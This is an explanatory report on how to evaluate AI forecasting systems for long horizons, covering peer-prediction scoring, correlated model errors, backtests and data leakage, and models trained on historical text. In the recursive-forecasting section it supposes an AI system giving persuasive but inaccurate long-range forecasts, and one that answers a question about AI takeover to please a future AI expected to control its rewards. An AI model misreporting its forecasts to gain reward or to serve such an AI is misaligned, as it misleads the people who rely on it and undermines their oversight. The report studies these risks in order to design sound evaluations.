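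Suppose an evaluator asks 100 experts whether the chance of a new country testing by 2036 is above 10%. Thirty say yes, though every expert predicted that only 20 would. "Yes" scores ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20) = 0.41 and "no" scores ln(0.70 ÷ 0.80) = −0.13. Experts can expect to score best by answering honestly, because people can reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes "yes" will therefore expect that answer to be more common than others predict. The proof that honest answers form an equilibrium requires many respondents who share the same starting assumptions.

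MIT's laboratory page *bayesian truth serum* lists chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting among the method's uses. In 2017 Prelec and two colleagues developed the idea into a way to find the right answer by choosing the one that is more popular than people predicted. Many people wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg also expect to be outnumbered, so the correct answer gets more votes than predicted. The method works when some respondents know both the truth and the common mistake. Nobody knows whether a new country will test by 2036, though some experts may have better evidence than others.

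The truth serum would reveal very little about a panel made up of copies of one AI model. If the copies predict one another's answers correctly, the actual and predicted shares for each answer are equal, and every answer scores ln 1, or zero. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses a related method to evaluate language models. The method scores a model by how much its answer helps a second model predict a third model's answers, and the paper reports that it resists deception. But if all the models share a mistake, repeating it would also help the second model predict the third's answers.

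### Letting the last forecaster settle the question

In the self-resolving market that Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) propose in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, the final forecast takes the place of the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each one, the market closes with a fixed probability, such as 5%, so nobody knows in advance who will be last. If the last forecast is r, a forecaster who moved the market from p to q receives

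Payment = r ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

This is the expected improvement in log score over the previous forecast if r, the last forecast, is the true probability. Suppose a forecaster moves the nuclear question from 12% to 20%. The forecaster gains 0.056 if the last forecast is 25% and loses 0.023 if it is back at 12%. Repeating the previous forecast scores zero, so forecasters can't gain by simply agreeing with one another.

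The last forecaster has seen everyone else's answers, so they should be the best informed. But an earlier forecaster might exaggerate to influence the last one, because agreement on a confident forecast pays more than agreement on an uncertain one. If enough people with new information forecast in between, they reduce the exaggeration's influence until it is no longer profitable. The last few forecasters don't have enough people after them, so they get a flat fee.

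The proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes that forecasters are fully rational, share the same starting beliefs, and each have private evidence that is independent of the others' evidence, given the outcome. One expert's satellite image and another's diplomatic source might qualify, but ten models working from the same article all have the same piece of evidence.

Srinivasan and colleagues describe the experimental evidence on related methods as limited and mixed. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) criticizes the simpler idea of settling an ordinary market at its own final price, which it compares to a bubble with no underlying value. Researchers once settled markets on scientific replications this way because the replications were taking too long. The markets predicted 75% of the results correctly, but the traders had believed that the real results would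 determine their payments. Their success therefore doesn't show that a market works when traders know it will never be checked against real results.

### What agreement among AI models is worth

Suppose an evaluator puts the nuclear question to ten AI models and they all answer about 12%. The value of that agreement depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. If k forecasters are about equally good and the average correlation between their errors is r, they are worth roughly this many independent forecasters:

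Effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

| Correlation of errors | 3 models | 10 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges of similar ability.

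Other tests found the same problem. In the main test in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), ten model judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and the most accurate models were even less independent of one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

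Agreement between models can be much better evidence on tasks other than forecasting. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement between different models was the best practical way to pick correct answers to hard reasoning problems, because the models' errors on those problems were less correlated. A mathematical mistake can lead to many different wrong numbers, so two models will seldom reach the same one by chance. Two forecasts can more easily be wrong in the same way, because a probability can only be too high or too low.

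The evidence on forecasting itself is harder to interpret. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested three older models from different companies on 568 resolved questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three work like a single oracle with some noise. But Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so errors can correlate even when the forecasts are unrelated. If two people guessed independently at random on questions where half resolve Yes, with guesses that average 50% and have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86. A more convincing sign of shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of Yes, by 7 to 14 points on average.

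Models can also agree because they are all roughly right. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast 104 football matches so similarly that averaging their forecasts improved the Brier score by only 0.0047 over the typical model. But the best model scored 0.497, about the same as bookmakers' odds (0.498), so there may have been little error left to remove.

An evaluator building a panel should look for forecasters that are accurate but also different from one another. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the forecasting company Mantic tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but leaving it out of the best team lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3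 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, since they could largely replace each other. These figures are only rough, because the researchers chose the best team using the same 113 questions on which they scored it.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, used a statistical method to weight 15 models. Models with more independent errors received larger weights (a correlation of 0.48), and the weights were almost unrelated to accuracy. On 94 new questions, the weighted combination had a Brier score of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for a simple average. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so much of the improvement may have come from learning to discount the models' forecasts.

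Like language models, statistical models can share errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined models that forecast COVID-19 cases in the United States. If these had been unbiased and their errors independent, combining them should have given a 97% improvement, but the actual improvement was 34%.

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that discussion made forecasts more accurate in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of the same model. Giving each model different evidence also kept the models from simply following one another. For the nuclear question, a human panel and a base rate would probably add more to one good AI forecast than ten similar models would.

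### Whether the system's revisions are predictable

A forecast made in December 2027 can draw on a year of news unavailable in December 2026. If the later forecast is the right probability given that news, the evaluator can score earlier forecasts by their distance from it. On average, this ranks forecasters in the same order as scoring them against the outcome would.

Later forecasts from the same system also test its consistency. A forecast should equal the average of the later forecasts its forecaster expects, so nobody should be able to predict whether the next revision will be up or down on average. Srinivasan and colleagues show that the same rule holds between two forecasters with shared starting assumptions, if the later one sees the earlier one's honest forecast and believes it. The rule can therefore also apply when a developer replaces the system with a newer version.

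Suppose the evaluator repeats the nuclear question every three months, always with the deadline of 2036, and no new country tests in 2027. The last column shows what the forecasts should be if the risk is constant and there is no relevant news:

| Date | System's forecast | Forecast with constant risk |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 12% | 12.0% |
| March 2027 | 13% | 11.7% |
| June 2027 | 14% | 11.4% |
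| September 2027 | 15% | 11.2% |
| December 2027 | 16% | 10.9% |

The constant-risk forecast falls in each quarter without a test because less time remains. This doesn't break the rule, because each quarter also carries a small chance of a jump to 100%, which balances the small decline. The system's own forecast rises by one percentage point each quarter. If the system could have predicted in December 2026 that its forecast would be 16% a year later, it should have forecast 16% then.

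One such series doesn't prove that anything is wrong. There may have been bad news every quarter. A sound forecast can also rise steadily for a while if there is some chance of a sudden fall, as when a country slowly prepares a test site but might abandon it after a treaty. The evaluator therefore needs revisions from many questions, and can fit a line to them:

Next revision = a + b × last revision

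Both a and b should be about zero. If a is zero and b is 0.5, a rise of one point tends to be followed by a rise of half a point, then a quarter, and so on. These later rises add up to another full point, so the system reacts too slowly and should have moved two points at once. A negative b means it overreacts. As with scores, related questions don't count as separate evidence.

The rule also limits how much forecasts should move. Unpredictable revisions are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up to the variance of the outcome. For a starting forecast of p, the total by the time the question resolves is p(1 − p), which is 0.1056 for a forecast of 12%. A system that switches between 8% and 16% every month adds 0.0064 each time, so after 17 months it exceeds the total expected over all ten years. Dramatic news could explain that much movement on one question, but not on average over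 a large and varied set.

These tests can find faults long before 2036, but a system that ignored all news and answered 12% every quarter would have no revisions to predict. Its forecasts would look suspicious only after enough years had passed without the event that the probability should have fallen because less time remained.

### Recursive forecasting

Developers could also use later forecasts to train a system. Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, which the AI safety organization Redwood Research published in April 2026, proposes a way to do this. It describes a hypothetical AI system that makes excellent one-month forecasts but gives persuasive and inaccurate answers about events three months away. During training, the system's developer could check only forecasts that resolved within about a month, and graded longer ones immediately by how good they looked. The system may be capable of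 better long-range forecasts, but its training never rewarded it for making them.

Arun's solution is to divide the long forecast into a chain of short ones. For an election on 7 November, the chain works like this:

1. On 7 August, the system predicts the answer it will give on 7 September.
2. On 7 September, it predicts the answer it will give on 7 October. The developer rewards the August answer for being close to this one.
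3. On 7 October, it forecasts the election. The developer rewards the September answer for being close to this forecast.
4. On 7 November, the developer scores the October forecast against the result.

Suppose the system's answers in August, September and October are 55%, 60% and 70%, and the candidate wins in November. The first two answers are scored against the next month's answer and the last against the result, so the squared errors are 0.0025, 0.01 and 0.09. Every reward arrives about a month after the answer, although the August answer is indirectly about an event three months away. If the system could foresee in August a mistake in its September answer, it should be able to avoid that mistake in September, when it also has a reward at stake. The same reasoning applies at each step, so the best strategy is to forecast the actual result throughout.

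The method closely resembles temporal difference learning, in which a program improves its estimate of a situation by comparing it with its estimate of the next one. The update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the August forecast and V(s′) is the September forecast. The immediate reward r is 0 because there is no election result yet, and γ is 1 because later results count in full. The step size α controls how far the estimate moves. If α is 0.1, the August estimate moves from 55% to 55.5%. Temporal difference learning normally teaches a program a skill through many repetitions. Arun mainly wants to give a system that already has the skill a reason to use it. The developer therefore explains the rules to the system, and its forecasts might improve even before any training.

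A bias can build up along the chain. If the system is bad at forecasting elections, that weakness enters once, in the last forecast. But if it adds one percentage point to every answer, then with ten yearly links, a nuclear forecast that should be 12% would start at 22%. Arun notes that such a bias grows linearly under the Brier score but exponentially under the logarithmic score. Training should reduce it, because each answer will on average be a point higher than the one it was supposed to predict. The evaluator could also detect it as a predictable downward drift, after allowing for the shrinking time left for the event to happen.

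The chain has to end with a true outcome, because otherwise a system could score perfectly by repeating any answer. A system that says 90% at every link predicts its next answer perfectly, and so does one that says 12%. Their scores differ only at the last link, where the forecast is compared with the outcome. If no new country tests, the final Brier scores are 0.81 for the first system and 0.0144 for the second.

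The system also has to believe that the developer will give it the rewards, and the developer has to keep control of them until the end. Arun gives the example of asking a system whether AI will take over. If the system expects a future AI to control its rewards after a takeover, it may give whatever answer that AI would reward. Forecasts that influence the event they predict are also a problem, as they are for any scoring method.

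Recursive forecasting has been proposed but not yet tried in experiments. A developer could try it on questions that resolve in six months and check whether the first forecasts in the chain are more accurate than direct six-month forecasts. With one link per month, the chain for the nuclear question would have 120 links. The system could receive its first reward in January 2027, but no reward would depend directly on whether a new country had tested until one did or 2036 ended.

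## Testing the system on periods that are already over

In a backtest, an evaluator asks the system to predict events that have already happened but that it hasn't learned about, so the evaluator can score the predictions within hours.

### How a backtest works

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, describe a typical one:

1. Fix a past date, such as 1 July 2026.
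2. Collect questions that were open on that date and have since resolved. One asks whether the first estimate of British economic growth for April to June would exceed 0.6%. The official figure came out on 13 August.
3. Give the system search tools that return only what was public on 1 July.
4. Ask for a probability and score it at once against the recorded answer.

Eight models each answered 287 such questions. The best model's error was about 31% lower than the error from always answering 50%. On the 54 questions that matched a prediction market contract, six of the models had scores close to that of the market price on 1 July.

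FutureSearch built a much larger set, Bench to the Future 3, to test its own forecasting system. According to *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (FutureSearch, 2026), the set has 1,907 questions, 1,515 with yes-or-no answers and 392 with numerical ones. Each question comes with tens of thousands of web pages that the company saved before the question resolved. One run of the whole set costs about $2,000.

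Every system answers the same questions using the same pages, so FutureSearch can compare two systems question by question, which removes much of the luck. Suppose one system gives an event a 12% chance and another gives it 15%. The first system's Brier score will be 0.76 worse if the event happens than if it doesn't, but the gap between the two systems' scores will change by only 0.06.

FutureSearch's system scored an average of 0.1217 (lower is better) and beat the best single model in its comparison, Claude Opus 4.8, by 0.010, give or take 0.003. Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 differed by only 0.0005, which could easily be luck. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so confirming a difference that small might take about 65,000 questions.

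Testing only on short-range questions may miss differences between systems that appear at longer range. FutureSearch ran Opus 4.8 with FutureSearch's own research software and with the model developer's software. The two versions were equally accurate on questions 30 days ahead. At 60 days, the developer's version had a worse Brier score, 0.154, while FutureSearch's stayed at about 0.145 (p = 0.03). This is one comparison among several, so the difference may not hold up.

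A team that keeps adjusting its system to one set of past questions may end up with a system that does well on little else. FutureSearch says that rankings in its backtests match rankings on live questions, but it still treats live tournaments as the real test. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) is stricter. It tests a method for spotting new research topics on six past years, but bases its claims about future performance only on sealed predictions whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

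### Replaying events day by day

The foreign ministry will probably want its nuclear forecast updated as news arrives. In most backtests, the system answers each question only once, so they can't show how well it revises its forecasts. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the first three months of 2026 day by day. On each simulated day, an AI system could search news articles published up to that date and change any of its forecasts. It learned the answers as questions resolved.

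The 330 questions came from Al Jazeera articles and had no list of options, so the system had to think of possible answers and give each a probability. Its score on a question was

Score = 1 − sum of (probability − outcome)²

The score is 1 minus the sum of the squared differences between each answer's probability and its outcome, which is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The sum covers every answer the system named, plus the correct one, at a probability of 0, if the system didn't name it. A perfect forecast scores 1 and giving no answer scores 0. A system that puts 50% on a single wrong answer scores 1 − (0.25 + 1), or −0.25, which is worse than giving no answer.

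The best system, GPT-5.5, ranked the right answer first in the end on about 25% of questions. The models with downloadable weights scored below zero on average when run with their recommended software. All of these models are now several months old, so the scores matter less than what the researchers learned about revising predictions.

When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 about each question afresh, one day before it resolved, it was right 31.2% of the time. When it had been updating its forecasts all along, it was right 24.8% of the time, although the same news was available. Part of the gap may be due to attention, since the fresh test involved only one question at a time. But a second experiment suggests that old forecasts also make a system less accurate. The researchers started five models from the weakest one's initial forecasts. None got its average score back up to zero by the end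 of March, though the models kept receiving evidence from resolved questions that the forecasts were bad.

An evaluator who asks for the nuclear forecast every three months should therefore also get one from a fresh copy of the system that has no access to the earlier answers. If the copy's forecast is 20% and the original's has only moved from 12% to 13%, the original may be adjusting too little from its first answer.

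### How the answers leak in

A backtest is not a valid test of forecasting if the system can work out what happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) lists several ways this can occur.

A question's inclusion in a backtest can reveal its answer if only one answer could have been confirmed by then. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if the question appears in a backtest in 2025, the answer must be No. Similarly, if an evaluator used the nuclear question in a backtest in 2031, a system with access to the date could infer that a new country had tested, because a No can't be confirmed until the end of 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% in another were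 trivial for a similar reason. Evaluators can avoid the problem by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the backtest, which for ten-year questions means waiting until the full ten years are over.

Writing questions after the outcome is known also causes leakage. One set, generated from news reports, asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, so the question suggests that a body was found. Even weak classifiers got more than 80% of that set's yes-or-no questions right. Selecting questions by how well the evidence pointed to the result has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues criticize a backtest called Hindcast for keeping only prediction markets where Reddit posts had strongly favoured the side that later won.

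To avoid this, Wang and colleagues find events in calendars, news and markets from before the forecast date, and set numerical thresholds by a fixed rule. In the growth question, the threshold was simply the previous quarter's figure. (They admit that some questions in their first set were nevertheless written by agents that could see the outcomes.)

Search engines are a third source of leaks, because their date limits are unreliable. Websites update old pages without changing the date, and a page with an old article may also show today's headlines. Even an unchanged page can be a clue if later events made it rank higher in the results. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only results from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic.

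Saving pages in advance solves the first problem but not necessarily the second. According to Wang and colleagues, the previous edition of Bench to the Future ranked its saved pages using live Google results, which its developers acknowledged as a possible leak. Wang and colleagues' archive ranks pages using only text from before the forecast date. They combine it with current web pages that an AI reviewer has checked without seeing the question or the answer. The reviewer withheld 16% of 302,561 pages. When it checked 3,087 pages more carefully, it found 14 it had let through that revealed later information. The archive alone produced about four-fifths of the improvement from searching, so leaks of this kind can't explain most of it.

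A model's training data may also extend past the cut-off its developer states. GPT-4o's official cut-off was October 2023, and it normally responded that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When the prompt gave its cut-off as November, it produced the correct date. This may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing Xi's visit in October. A safe backtest uses only events from after the model's release, or at least leaves a gap of a few months after the stated cut-off.

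Paleka and colleagues also describe faults that can make a score misleading even without leaks:

| Fault | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Copying people's forecasts | People had been betting since 2023 on whether AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, so a model could repeat their odds | Score the improvement over the human forecast |
| Gambling on one big event | In September 2024, a system treats one candidate's election as certain in all its forecasts for 2025, and has about a 50% chance of looking brilliant | Test from several starting dates, with different big events ahead |
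| Narrow topics | About half of an early set of 6,402 ForecastBench questions came from one database on armed conflict | Report results separately by topic |
| Relying on one score | Giving each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but says nothing about who is likely to win | Use several scores together |
| Training on past questions | A model that has learned who won an election can work out who won the primaries | None that is fully satisfactory, since training in date order teaches only short-range forecasting |

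### Why backtests are short

Most of the faults above can be fixed. The more serious limit for long-range forecasting is that a backtest can't start before the model's training data ends. If the imaginary system was trained on text up to the end of 2025, an evaluator in December 2026 can test it on about 11 months of events. A ten-year backtest would need a system whose training data ends by December 2016.

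Published tests cover even shorter periods. FutureSim covers three months, and the July set from Wang and colleagues covers roughly the same length of time. Wang and colleagues point out that a set of questions expires once developers train models on text from after its starting date, so each new model needs new questions. An evaluator could test an old model over a longer period, but the results would be about a model that nobody uses any more.

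Instructing a modern model to ignore the last ten years doesn't make it suitable for testing on that period. GPT-4o responded that it had no information about the Biden–Xi meeting and then gave the meeting's date, so such a response is weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

### Models that stop at a past year

Evaluators can train a new model only on text from before a chosen year, so that it has not seen the outcomes it is asked to predict. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on English books, newspapers, patents and court cases published before 1931. An evaluator could ask it for ten-year predictions about 1940 or fifty-year predictions about 1980, and check them against what happened.

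Several groups have built models like this. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on text up to 1913. Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, built a series of models with monthly cut-offs from 2013 to 2024. The table gives each model's size in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the amount of training text in tokens (words or parts of words).

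| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cut-off | Longest horizon with known answers by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | End of 1930 | 96 years |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 | 113 years |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several, 1913–1946 | 80 to 113 years |
| Kelly and colleagues' series | Up to 4 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Monthly, 2013–2024 | 2 to 13 years |

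*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), in a survey of such models, lists another series, ChronoGPT, with yearly cut-offs from 1999 to 2024. For the nuclear question, the most useful models would be those whose training data ends in December 2016. An evaluator could ask one of them whether a new country would conduct a nuclear test by the end of 2026. The answer is No unless a new country conducts one in the next few weeks.

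Models meant to be trained only on text from before a cutoff date can still contain information about later events. An earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws. The current version still contains some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Later text can enter the training data through a modern introduction to an old book or a wrong date in a library catalogue. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to long-running publications that the catalogue dated by their first volume.

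Researchers measured how much later information had leaked into several models by asking them about 1,744 historical events. The chat version of talkie showed real knowledge of 53.3% of the events from before its cut-off and 0.9% of those from after it. For TypewriterLM, the highest figures were 20.5% and 0.6%. The low rates for later events understate the leakage, because a model that can't recall about half of the events it was supposed to learn about will also fail to recall some of those that leaked. If talkie recalls leaked events as often as legitimate ones, about 1.7% of the later events leaked. Evaluators tend to ask about famous events, which are also the most likely to leak.

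Training such a model to answer questions brings further risks. Levine and colleagues used a modern AI model to grade talkie's answers during training, and admit that this shaped talkie's behaviour in anachronistic ways. To teach TypewriterLM to answer questions, Luo and colleagues used only training answers whose words all came from an old source text or a short list of common words such as "the". This is safer, but TypewriterLM follows instructions less well than talkie on some measures.

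### What the historical models have forecast so far

No one seems to have published a set of scored ten- or fifty-year forecasts from any of these models. The closest test for talkie measured how surprising it found short descriptions of nearly 5,000 later and earlier events:

Surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives to the text) ÷ length of the text in bytes

For example, if talkie gives a 100-byte sentence a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰, the surprise is 1.2 bits per byte. Average surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

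An evaluator can learn little about talkie's skill as a forecaster from this rise in surprise. A sentence about a television broadcast would surprise a 1930 model partly because of its vocabulary, even if the model had predicted such an invention. The rise isn't even clear evidence of when a model's knowledge ends. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of models trained on classical Chinese, found that models of older text showed more surprise at text from later years whether or not their training text stopped in 1840. One of them had been trained on a collection that included the test text.

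A better test would compare the probabilities that a model gives to two sentences that differ only in the outcome, such as "the treaty was renewed in 1940" and "the treaty was not renewed in 1940". This may also suit models trained only on historical text better than asking them to write an answer. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the years from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when judged by the probability they gave each answer, but were much worse than commercial models at writing answers.

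Talkie's written predictions are hard to score. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the model called a second world war unlikely and described 2026 as a world of steamships and railways. The first answer came without a probability, so nobody can tell whether it was a bad forecast or a reasonable one that turned out wrong. The model gave that answer even though it had picked up some details of the war, so leaked information evidently doesn't affect every answer.

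Kelly and colleagues come nearest to a real forecasting test. They used their models' numerical summaries of text to choose investments, and the resulting portfolios earned good returns for the risk taken, nearly matching portfolios based on models that had seen later text. This suggests that a strict cut-off on training text needn't reduce accuracy much, but choosing investments is a different task from estimating the probability of a war ten years ahead.

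Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has proposed a harder test of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This would test for a discovery rather than a forecast, but the evaluator would face the same problems. TypewriterLM's cut-off is two years too late. TypewriterLM and talkie both learned mainly from English text, while much of the important physics was in German. The person asking the questions would also know the answer and could easily steer the model towards it.

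Even a clean set of long-range forecasts from talkie wouldn't show how good the imaginary system is. Talkie scored 49.8% on a test of everyday common sense, about the same as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. A modern model less than a third of talkie's size scored 65.9%. Levine and colleagues planned a model comparable to GPT-3 for summer 2026 and estimated that they could collect enough old text to match the original ChatGPT, which is still far behind today's systems.

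These models could be more useful for measuring how quickly accuracy falls as the horizon grows. An evaluator could ask the December 2016 model hundreds of questions about 2017, 2021 and 2026, and compare the scores. With models of several sizes, the evaluator could also test whether accuracy falls more slowly for larger ones. The results would cover only one decade, though, and a single pandemic affected much of it. Using models with cut-offs in each month of 2016 wouldn't help, because the ten-year periods would overlap almost completely. The evaluator would need cut-offs decades apart, but there is much less text to train on from before the internet.

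### A simulated year in business

A backtest can't show how a plan that nobody followed would have turned out, but a simulation can, as with the Freeciv games.

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) puts AI models in charge of a simulated start-up for one year. The company begins with $200,000 and a fixed staff. Over hundreds of turns, the model chooses contracts, assigns employees and tries to cover a growing wage bill. Work for a regular client gradually becomes easier, so building relationships early helps. But about a third of the contracts come from clients who secretly increase the workload after the model accepts, so it almost always misses the deadline and incurs a penalty. The model sees only its last 20 turns, so it has to write down anything it will need later.

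The researchers ran 12 models three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finishing with $1.27 million on average, and two others passed $1 million. Seven of the 12 ended below the $200,000 they started with. Failing to spot the bad clients accounted for 47% of bankruptcies, and in about two-thirds of the runs the model's notes never listed any clients to avoid. Newer models would probably do better, and three runs each are too few to separate models with similar results.

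A high score shows that a model can pursue a goal over hundreds of steps, keep useful notes and learn from failures whose cause it can't see directly. Those abilities would also matter for managing a railway project. But, as in Freeciv, the rules of the simulated business never change. Employees don't leave, and a client who cheats in February will still cheat in November. Over ten years, a railway's managers might face a new government, a steel shortage or a change in how people travel, and the plan's success could depend on events that no simulator's designer thought to include.

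Failure in a simulation is more informative than success. A model that can't remember which clients cheated it during a simulated year is unlikely to manage contractors well for ten real years, but a model that makes a million dollars in the simulation may still manage them badly.

The transport department could learn more by having the system write its plan before each run and forecast a range for the company's final funds. After a hundred runs, the department could check how often the result fell within the range and whether the system was too optimistic about its own plans, without waiting for the railway line to be finished.

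## How far short-range accuracy carries over to long horizons

Suppose the imaginary system has matched the best human forecasters on several hundred questions with horizons of about three months. The foreign ministry wants to know whether that record is a good reason to trust the 12% forecast for 2036, whose horizon is forty times as long. The obvious approach is to measure how quickly accuracy falls as the horizon grows, then extend the curve to ten years.

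### Plotting accuracy against horizon

An evaluator draws the curve by grouping past forecasts by horizon and averaging the Brier scores at each one. But the questions usually change with the horizon, so the curve reflects both the forecaster's skill and the questions' difficulty.

A forecaster's scores can get worse at longer horizons even if their knowledge doesn't. Suppose an event has a constant 1.27% chance of happening each year, or 12% over ten years, and a forecaster knows this. Their expected Brier score is q(1 − q), where q is the true probability. That is 0.013 for a one-year question and 0.106 for a ten-year one, which is about eight times worse.

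The choice of questions can also have the opposite effect. The table covers 47,548 predictions that hobbyists recorded on the website PredictionBook. Its last column gives the average score the same forecasts would have received if they had been perfectly calibrated.

| Horizon | Forecasts | Brier score | Score if perfectly calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
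| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

Forecasts more than five years ahead scored better than forecasts for the coming year. The distant future is probably not easier to predict, though. The difference between the last two columns is between 0.022 and 0.024 at every horizon, so nearly all the improvement came from people giving probabilities closer to 0 or 100% on the longer questions. They could do this because the longer questions were probably easier. On any one question, early forecasts tended to be less accurate than late ones, as one would expect. (Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.)

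On Metaculus, the crowd's forecasts on 798 questions had an average Brier score of 0.151 at horizons under a year, and 0.167 and 0.169 in two groups with longer horizons. Few of these questions had long horizons. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* counted only eight questions with a scorable forecast from five years before resolution.

On both sites, events in long-range forecasts happened less often than people predicted, and the gap grew with the horizon. A straight line fitted to the forecasts of PredictionBook's more active users would correct a 70% forecast to 64% at horizons under a year, but to 49% at horizons over five years. The same line would correct the system's 12% to slightly below zero, so it is too crude for rare events.

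Extending a curve adds a further problem, because the answer depends on the shape of the curve. Two reasonable choices are

Brier score = 0.25 ÷ (1 + e^(c − kt))

Brier score = 0.25 × (1 − e^(−kt))

where t is the horizon and the evaluator chooses c and k to fit the data. Both curves rise towards 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. With about 45,000 forecasts from each site, the first curve reaches 0.24, which is hardly better than guessing, after 3.6 years on Metaculus and 18 years on PredictionBook. The second reaches it after 75 days and less than one day. Individual scores are so noisy that the two curves fit almost equally well, even though the last figure is absurd.

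A better test would use the same questions at every horizon, asking, for instance, in 2026, 2031 and 2035 about an event in 2036. An evaluator who can't wait that long could ask about the same quantity one month, one year and five years ahead, and compare each forecast with a baseline for that horizon.

### What AI systems' scores show

ForecastBench uses the second design, but its early results by horizon don't form a clear curve. Karger and colleagues compared superforecasters with the best language model in their 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

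| Horizon | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.163 | 0.121 |
| 90 days | 0.151 | 0.172 |
| 180 days | 0.110 | 0.082 |

The model and the superforecasters both scored best at 180 days, and the model beat the superforecasters only at 90 days. With between 110 and 169 forecasts at each horizon, luck could account for much of this. Newer systems have since matched superforecasters on the benchmark, but mostly on short-horizon questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the questions resolved so far favour short horizons and subjects with plenty of data.

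In another test, AI systems seem to improve as the horizon grows. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) had ten models forecast 150 prediction markets at five points between opening and closing. The markets lasted from 2 to 337 days. Just after opening, four of the models beat the market price, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, had a skill score of 0.17 against it. Just before closing, all ten did much worse than the price, and Claude Opus 4.5's score fell to −0.83. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* found a similar pattern.

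The market price improves quickly as news arrives, so it becomes a harder baseline to beat. If the price's Brier score is 0.05 near the end, a model that scores 0.09 has a skill score of −0.8, even if 0.09 is its best score of the period. These results therefore don't show that the models forecast distant events more accurately than near ones. AI may have its largest advantage over a market when traders have little information, which is mildly encouraging for ten-year questions, but none of these markets lasted a year.

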